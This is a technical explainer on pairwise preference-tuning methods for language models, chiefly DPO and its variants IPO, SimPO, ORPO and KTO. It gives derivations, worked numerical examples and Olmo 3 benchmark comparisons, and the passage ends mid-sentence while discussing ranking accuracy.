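# Pairwise preference objectives in fine-tuning: what limits them and what their gains depend on

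## Preference pairs, reference models and how a gain is measured

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful and better at following instructions, and some now also use it to improve reasoning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, is the best-known way to train on these pairs with a single loss function. DPO and its many variants have a pairwise objective, meaning the loss compares the model's probabilities for the better and worse responses.

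### From pretraining to preference tuning

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because many documents continue that way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example responses to prompts, raising the probability of each response, so that the model answers questions. Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model.

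*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, SFT used about 2.25 million examples, preference tuning drew on 200,000 pairs, and the final reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days of computing, and the later stages took about nine.

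Every stage adjusts the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model is usually called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Because these products are so small, the formulas of preference tuning work with logarithms, and mostly with the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same response. One model is the policy in training, and the other is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, that the method uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

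### A preference pair and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In an invented example, the prompt reads: "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. Is it dead? Answer in at most 40 words." The chosen response reads: "No. That smell usually means the starter is hungry. Discard most of it, feed the rest with equal weights of flour and water, and repeat twice a day until the smell fades." The rejected response reads: "Sourdough starters are living cultures of wild yeast and bacteria, and many things can affect how they smell. There are several possible causes, including temperature, flour and age. If you are worried, it may be safest to throw it away and start again."

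The rejected response is vague, gives poor advice, and exceeds the word limit at 43 words. The label records only which response was preferred, not the margin or the reason.

The label does not have to come from a person. Most DPO today relies on labels from a strong language model, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of his course. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. They took every chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model is better overall. Both responses are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not write them. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, describes using on-policy data instead. The model being trained writes both responses, and a separate model ranks them.

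To get from labels to a training signal, nearly all of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a score *r*, and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and the sign between them means "preferred to". If the chosen sourdough answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that raters pick the chosen answer 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Under the model, if response A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.0, then A must lead C by 2.5 and win 92% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C.

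### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. First comes an explicit reward model. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen and *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected response. With the scores above, this loss is 0.20. Had the reward model given the two responses each other's scores, the loss would be 1.70, and the fitting would push the scores apart in the right direction.

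In the second stage the policy generates fresh responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Scores alone make a dangerous target. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of response, and outside them its scores are guesses, so that unrestrained optimisation tends to end in text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

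$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response, averaged over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. If only two responses were possible and the reference model gave each a probability of 50%, a policy that gave them 90% and 10% would have a divergence of 0.37. The divergence grows without limit as the policy shifts probability to responses that the reference model almost never gives.

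The coefficient beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes movement away from the reference model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the exact solution when every possible policy is allowed. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/beta), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1.5, the probability of the better one rises from 50% to 62% when beta is 3, to 82% when it is 1, and to 95% when it is 0.5. DPO starts from this solution and replaces both stages of RLHF with one loss on the preference pairs.

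### What counts as a gain

Claims that preference tuning improves instruction following rest mostly on two kinds of benchmark. The example items below are invented.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a strong language model as judge. For each prompt, the judge compares the tested model's response with that of a fixed baseline model and picks the better one. The win rate is roughly the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's response. An AlpacaEval 2 prompt might be "What should I ask the landlord when I view a flat?" Arena-Hard uses more demanding requests from real users, such as a request for a database query that finds customers whose spending fell three months in a row. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a fitted statistical model to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally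 long.

IFEval and IFBench score replies without a judge. Their prompts contain constraints that a short program can check, and the score is either the share of constraints satisfied or the share of prompts whose constraints are all satisfied. An IFEval prompt could be "Write a cover letter for a job in a library, entirely in lower case, with at least three bullet points and without the word 'passionate'." IFBench uses less familiar constraints, so a prompt might be "Describe a thunderstorm in four sentences, each one word longer than the sentence before." A reply can pass these checks and still be very bad, and the judge in AlpacaEval 2 may prefer a reply that ignores a word limit.

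A benchmark score alone is no evidence of what preference tuning contributed. *Ministral 3* reports 55.1 on Arena-Hard for its 14-billion-parameter instruction model and 43.6 for Google's Gemma 3 12B, but the two models differ in pretraining, SFT data and much else. Crediting a gain to one stage requires comparing the same model before and after that stage. Ettinger and colleagues publish that comparison for both the model that reasons before answering (Think) and the one that answers directly (Instruct).

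| 32-billion-parameter model | Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2; longer run 69.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0; longer run 93.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6; longer run 68.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
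| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

DPO raised the judged win rate of both models, by 9.5 and 27.5 points. Its effect on the checkable constraints was mixed. Think's scores fell on both benchmarks, while Instruct stayed flat on IFEval and gained 6.6 points on IFBench. Reinforcement learning then improved the constraint scores but reversed part of the gain in win rate, or all of it in Think's longer run. Some of these differences are small. The standard deviation across repeated runs was typically about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, and Think's loss on IFEval is 1.4 points in a second table of the same report, instead of 3.3. But the 7-billion-parameter Think model also fell after DPO, by 2.0 points on IFEval and 1.7 on IFBench. The rise on IFEval after reinforcement learning should also count for less, because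 the training prompts contained the types of constraint found in IFEval, whereas IFBench tests types that the training left out.

### Where pairwise tuning stands in practice

The reinforcement learning in that last column differs from RLHF. Where a program can decide whether a response is right, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, running code against tests or counting words, the result of the check can serve as the reward. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and since 2025 it has taken over much of the work of improving reasoning. (Olmo 3 adds scores from a model judge for open-ended chat.)

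Pairwise tuning is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model trained on, describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a modern recipe. Their order varies, and Ettinger and colleagues put DPO before reinforcement learning and tested that choice on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Averaged over ten benchmarks, SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, and SFT with DPO 72.7. The full sequence scored highest, at 74.1. These are single runs, so the 0.8-point gap between adding only DPO and adding only reinforcement learning means little.

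Other developers train on preference pairs at or near the end. Mistral's reasoning models go through SFT and reinforcement learning, then finish with an online form of DPO, which *Ministral 3* presents as a way to improve conversation and bring the model closer to users' preferences. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss weights both responses by these probabilities instead of labelling one the winner and the other the loser. Mistral's instruction models skip reinforcement learning and go from SFT straight to online DPO. According to the report, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) also run DPO after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in *Apertus 1.5*, a fully open model family from Switzerland. In a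 final stage, they train the smaller model on a published charter of principles.

NVIDIA still uses preferences, but applies them through a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning on tasks, the second on software engineering, followed by RLHF to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) merges RLHF with training on checkable rewards, so that each sample is either verified by a program or scored by a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards.

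Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, hypothesizes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering staff to use methods that can reach higher performance. This is hard for outsiders to test because the companies with the strongest closed models publish little about how they train them. Among developers who do publish their methods, pairwise objectives were still in use in October 2026, generally as one stage among several.

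The Olmo 3 figures leave three questions open. What does a pairwise objective optimise, if a model can win many more comparisons while satisfying fewer constraints? What do the measured gains depend on: the loss, the source of the responses, the difference in quality between them, the prompts, or the judge? Does the base model limit the gains, given that training on a few hundred thousand pairs follows pretraining on trillions of tokens and may only bring out abilities the model already has?

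## How direct preference optimisation becomes a classification problem

RLHF needs two training stages because preference pairs carry information about rewards, but the developer wants a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows how to write the reward in terms of the policy, so that the pairs can train the policy directly. The derivation has four steps, each with its own assumptions.

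### From the penalised objective to the loss

Take one prompt *x* and any reward function *r*. Both parts of the RLHF objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

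The result would itself be a Kullback-Leibler divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Over all responses, however, the denominator adds up to

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and not to one. Dividing it by *Z*(*x*) gives a proper distribution, π\*, and the quantity to minimise becomes the divergence of π from π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). The policy has no influence on *Z*(*x*), and the divergence is smallest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore

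$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This step assumes that beta is positive and that the policy can represent any distribution, which no network with a fixed number of parameters can do. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward, so Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

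Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that beta is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward) gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing these by their sum, *Z* = 2.154, gives the best policy's probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. Nobody can compute *Z* for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens.

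The next step avoids that sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-ratios of the three responses are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each equals the response's reward minus log *Z*, which is 0.77. The best policy therefore determines the reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so the missing constant can be ignored. Among all the reward functions that differ in this way, exactly one equals beta times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference model, and this is the policy's implicit reward.

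Now the Bradley-Terry model comes in. It uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

*Z* cancels only when responses are compared, since a rating of a single response would leave it in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for full rankings of several responses, in which *Z* drops out in the same way. The cancellation also requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

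The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

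The statistical assumption here is that the labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and that the data contain enough of them, over enough of the possible responses, to determine the policy. If every assumption held, minimising the DPO loss would give the same policy as RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and a perfect reinforcement learning algorithm.

Rafailov and colleagues intend the reference model to be the model that wrote the responses. When they had only a public dataset of responses from an unknown model, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the unknown model.

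A training step on one pair needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. The policy generates no text during training. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its two log-probabilities for every pair in advance. Lambert gives the whole loss in four lines of code.

### A classifier whose input is a pair

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the classification problem explicitly. The input is a prompt with two responses, in either order. The label *A* is +1 if the first response is the preferred one and −1 if the second is. The classifier's score is the difference of the implicit rewards,

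$$f(x,y_1,y_2) = \hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The predicted probability that the first response wins is σ(*f*), and the loss is log(1 + e<sup>−*Af*</sup>), which is the loss of binary logistic regression. Standard logistic regression computes the score as a weighted sum of the input's features. DPO does the same when the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features minus a normalising constant. The features of a pair are then the differences between the features of its two responses, and training fits the changes in the weights from those of the reference model. The loss is the same for a neural network, although the score then depends on the parameters in a far more complicated way.

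Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so every label is +1. An ordinary classifier could get perfect accuracy on such data by always predicting +1. DPO's classifier cannot do this, because it has no intercept that could favour the first position, and swapping the two responses reverses the sign of its score.

The classifier is right about a pair when the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Written out, that condition is

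$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} > \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

so training has to raise the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, compared with where the reference model had them. Wills and colleagues prove that lowering the loss achieves this. If a policy's average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by ε, its accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible accuracy. An excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0002 allows up to two. The best possible accuracy may itself be well below 100%. If 82% of raters prefer one response, no classifier can agree with more than 82% of their labels on that pair.

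The guarantee covers only the classification. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can become less probable while their ratio moves in the right direction, and that high accuracy alone does not show that the policy writes better.

### One pair, before and after an update

In a hypothetical pair, the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one. Beta is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. Training starts from the reference model, and after some updates the policy's log-probabilities are −39 and −41.

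| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −40 | −39 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −38 | −41 |
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0 | 0.1 × (−39 + 40) = 0.1 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected response | 0 | 0.1 × (−41 + 38) = −0.3 |
| Margin (difference of implicit rewards) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Predicted probability that the chosen response wins | 50% | 60% |
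| Loss | 0.693 | 0.513 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Apart from the log-probabilities, the values in the "before" column are the same for every pair in every DPO run. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, however much the two answers differ in quality.

The rejected response was at first about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one, and that ratio is now reversed. The odds have shifted by a factor of 55, but the predicted preference has moved only from 50% to 60%. A small beta converts a large change in probabilities into a small change in reward, so the policy has to change a lot before the loss on the pair becomes small. With a beta of 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same shift would give a margin of 2, a predicted preference of 88% and a gradient weight of 0.12.

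The gradient shows where the weight comes from:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(g_c - g_r)\,\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(-f(x,y_c,y_r)\big)$$

*g*<sub>c</sub> and *g*<sub>r</sub> are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response, and *w* is the weight. An update moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so *g*<sub>c</sub> pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and *g*<sub>r</sub> pushes that of the rejected response down. The weight is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at the start, falls towards zero as the margin grows, and approaches one when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong. Pairs that the policy still gets wrong therefore dominate the training. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this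 weight. A log-probability has no lower bound, so constant pressure on the rejected response can keep making it less likely indefinitely.

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the gradients of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in one form, in which a coefficient on each token's log-probability gradient sets the direction and size of the step. In DPO, every token of the chosen response has the same coefficient, beta times the weight, and every token of the rejected response has the negative of that number. The rejected sourdough answer opens with a true sentence about wild yeast and bacteria, and the loss pushes down the probability of that sentence with the same coefficient as the advice to throw the starter away. The terms cancel only where the two responses begin with identical words.

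### Deterministic labels and the unbounded margin

Suppose that a share *p* of raters prefer the chosen response. The average DPO loss over their labels, for a margin *m*, is

$$p \log(1 + e^{-m}) + (1-p) \log(1 + e^{m})$$

and the minimum lies at *m* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of the preference. That is 1.5 when 82% of raters agree and 4.6 when 99% do. When all of them agree, there is no finite minimum. The loss is 0.513 at a margin of 0.4, 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and a larger margin is always better.

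Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, based an objection to DPO on this. Beta is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but an infinite margin requires an infinite log-ratio at any value of beta, so the policy with the lowest loss gives the rejected response zero probability relative to the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection, saying that DPO overfits to the preference data and weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model.

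Preference labels are normally unanimous, even if raters would rarely all agree. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that datasets commonly hold just one pair of responses for each prompt, and that the Bradley-Terry reward difference that best fits a single one-sided comparison is infinite. If 82% of people would prefer the chosen sourdough answer but the dataset holds only one person's label, the recorded preference is 100%.

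The same problem occurs in ordinary logistic regression, where statisticians call it separation. When some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. A network with 32 billion parameters can very probably separate 200,000 pairs.

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so it has the same tendency. In RLHF, however, reward model training ends with finite scores, and reinforcement learning then applies the penalty to them. DPO has no later stage in which the penalty could take effect.

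The proposed remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its starting point is a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy generates a response *y*, the opposing response *y*′ is drawn from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the probability that *y* beats *y*′. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(average Ψ/β) and normalises the results.

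If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average of Ψ for a response is its reward minus a constant. The solution is then the one DPO starts from, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) also notes. But the log-odds go to infinity as a preference approaches certainty. IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(*p*) = *p*, which stays bounded because a probability cannot exceed one.

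A case with two responses shows what follows. Let the opponent be either response with equal probability, and let the chosen response always beat the rejected one. The chosen response meets itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance, and wins otherwise, so it wins 75% of its contests. The rejected response wins 25%. The difference is one half, and in the best policy the log-ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by 1/(2β). IPO trains towards this number with a squared loss:

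$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Multiplying the IPO loss by β² gives (*m* − ½)², where *m* is the same margin as in DPO. With a beta of 0.1, the target is a log-ratio difference of 5, which shifts the odds by a factor of 148. The pair in the table has reached 4, so IPO would increase its difference only a little more. Past the target, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the margin. With a beta of 1, the target shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.6, so beta again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. When raters disagree and the data contain their separate labels, the best margin under IPO is *p* − ½. For an 82% preference, that is 0.32, compared with 1.5 under DPO.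 *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that, for a log-linear policy, IPO reduces to linear regression, which has an exact solution.

How much the objection matters depends on how close training comes to the minimum. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* cites an experiment in which DPO overfits and IPO does not, but the experiment uses a synthetic bandit, a toy problem in which a policy chooses among a few actions. A language model trained for one pass over its pairs at a learning rate of about one millionth stays further from the minimum, because the gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows and the run ends long before the margin becomes extreme.

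The original DPO paper includes a test with deterministic labels. Rafailov and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 complete the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and always labelled the more positive completion of a pair as chosen. Across settings of beta from 0.05 to 5, with measurements every 100 training steps, DPO reached higher rewards at a given divergence from the reference model than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO did worse even when it had the true reward, so it had not reached the best solution to its own objective, and the experiment provides little evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning. It does show that one-sided labels need not drive DPO far from the reference model within a run of ordinary length. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues are still right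 that beta alone does not bound the margin at the minimum of the loss on such labels. In practice, the length of training and the learning rate also help limit it.

Conservative DPO, another variant in Lambert's lecture, also makes the target finite, by treating each label as wrong with a small probability. If that probability is 10%, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Mistral's online DPO, which weights both responses by a reward model's estimate of the preference, has a finite target for the same reason. None of these losses fixes the probability of either response separately. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO and DPO both limit how far the ratio between two responses moves from the reference ratio, but each response's own probability may drift.

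### Related objectives in one form

Most of the alternatives to DPO also give each response a score *s* and apply some function to the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(d) + \text{extra term}, \qquad d = s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)$$

They differ in what they use as the score, in the function ℓ, and in whether they add a term. Whether these choices change the results is an empirical question. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens in a response and *q* is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last column applies each score to the worked pair, assuming the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one 50. Beta is 0.1 for DPO and IPO, 2 for SimPO and 5 for length-normalised DPO.

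| Objective | Score *s* | Function ℓ(*d*) | Extra term | *d* before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | none | 0 → 0.4 |
| IPO | $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $(d-\tfrac12)^2$ | none | 0 → 0.4 |
| SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) | $\log \pi_\theta$ | $\max(0, \delta-d)$ | SFT loss on a good response | −2 → 2 |
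| Length-normalised DPO | $(\beta/n) \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | none | 0 → 0.425 |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | $(\beta/n) \log \pi_\theta$ | $\log(1+e^{-(d-\gamma)})$ | none | −0.48 → −0.31 |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$ | $\lambda\log(1+e^{-d})$ | SFT loss on the chosen response | −0.41 → −0.26 |

SLiC-HF dates from the same time as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives its loss as a hinge function plus an extra term. The hinge function, max(0, δ − *d*), is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ. If δ is 1, the worked pair has a hinge loss of 3 before the update and 0 after it, so it then contributes nothing to the ranking part of the gradient. Under DPO the pair would still contribute, though less and less. SLiC-HF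 also compares the policy's own probabilities, with no reference model in the loss. The extra term keeps the policy writing sensible text by raising the probability of a good response, taken either from the SFT data or from the top of a ranked list of the SFT model's own candidates.

The length-normalised form of DPO, which the Olmo 3 team used, keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so in plain DPO a long response can get a large implicit reward from tiny changes at each position. Dividing by length gives the average change per token instead. This average is smaller than the sum, so beta has to be much larger. At a beta of 0.1, the worked pair's margin would be only 0.0085.

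SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. This saves memory and computing, and it bases the score on the probabilities the policy uses to generate text. The constant γ sets the minimum lead that the chosen response's score should have over the rejected one's. In the worked pair, the policy ends up giving the chosen response the higher total probability, but the longer, rejected response still has the higher average per token, so SimPO still ranks the pair wrongly. Without a reference model, the loss also doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

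ORPO merges preference tuning with SFT. Its main term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and a second term, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the chosen response's average token relative to the rejected one's. Training can start from the base model, with no separate SFT stage and no reference model. The SFT term pushes up the chosen response's probability regardless of how it compares with the rejected response's, which plain DPO does not do.

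The objective that *KTO* (2024) introduced, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, falls outside this form because it needs no pairs. Each training example is a single response with a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. With no second response to subtract, KTO measures the implicit reward against a common reference point *z*, an estimate of the policy's current divergence from the reference model:

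$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \beta z\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta z - \hat r(x,y)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The two coefficients let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other. The reference point comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. If the two responses in the worked pair were separate examples, with both coefficients at 1 and *z* at zero, the desirable one would have a loss of 0.475 and the undesirable one 0.426, each computed without the other. The loss flattens at both ends, so an example that the policy gets badly wrong has little influence on training, whereas DPO would give a badly misranked pair nearly full weight.

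## Why ranking pairs correctly need not improve what a model writes

The DPO loss compares two existing responses, but a user of the finished model sees a new response that the model samples, and the loss does not measure its quality. Whether training improves that response depends on how changing the probabilities of the two training responses affects the probabilities of everything else the model might write.

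### Rewards, rankings and samples

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Implicit-reward accuracy, the accuracy of the DPO classifier, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. The third quantity is the quality of sampled responses, which win rates and constraint checks are meant to estimate.

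The pair from the last section, with a beta of 0.1, shows how a model can learn to rank a pair correctly without improving what it writes. The table compares four possible states of the policy, starting with the reference model's log-probabilities.

| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Margin | Loss | Higher implicit reward | Higher probability | Chosen response compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
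| −40, −38 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | neither | rejected | unchanged |
| −39.5, −38.5 | 0.1 | 0.644 | chosen | rejected | 1.6 times as likely |
| −39, −41 | 0.4 | 0.513 | chosen | chosen | 2.7 times as likely |
| −42, −46 | 0.6 | 0.437 | chosen | chosen | 7.4 times less likely |

When the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are −39.5 and −38.5, the classifier ranks the pair correctly, yet the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response. The preferred response becomes the more likely one only when the margin exceeds 0.2, which means a loss below 0.598. The policy with the lowest loss in the table has made both responses less likely, and its loss fell because the rejected response's probability dropped further.

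All the probabilities in the table are below 10⁻¹⁶, so the policy will almost never write either response word for word. Training on the sourdough pair is useful only if it also makes other short, specific answers more likely and other vague ones less likely, and the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

### How often training corrects the reference model's order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, generalise the 0.598 threshold. Let *c* be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one, both under the reference model. The policy then ranks the pair correctly exactly when

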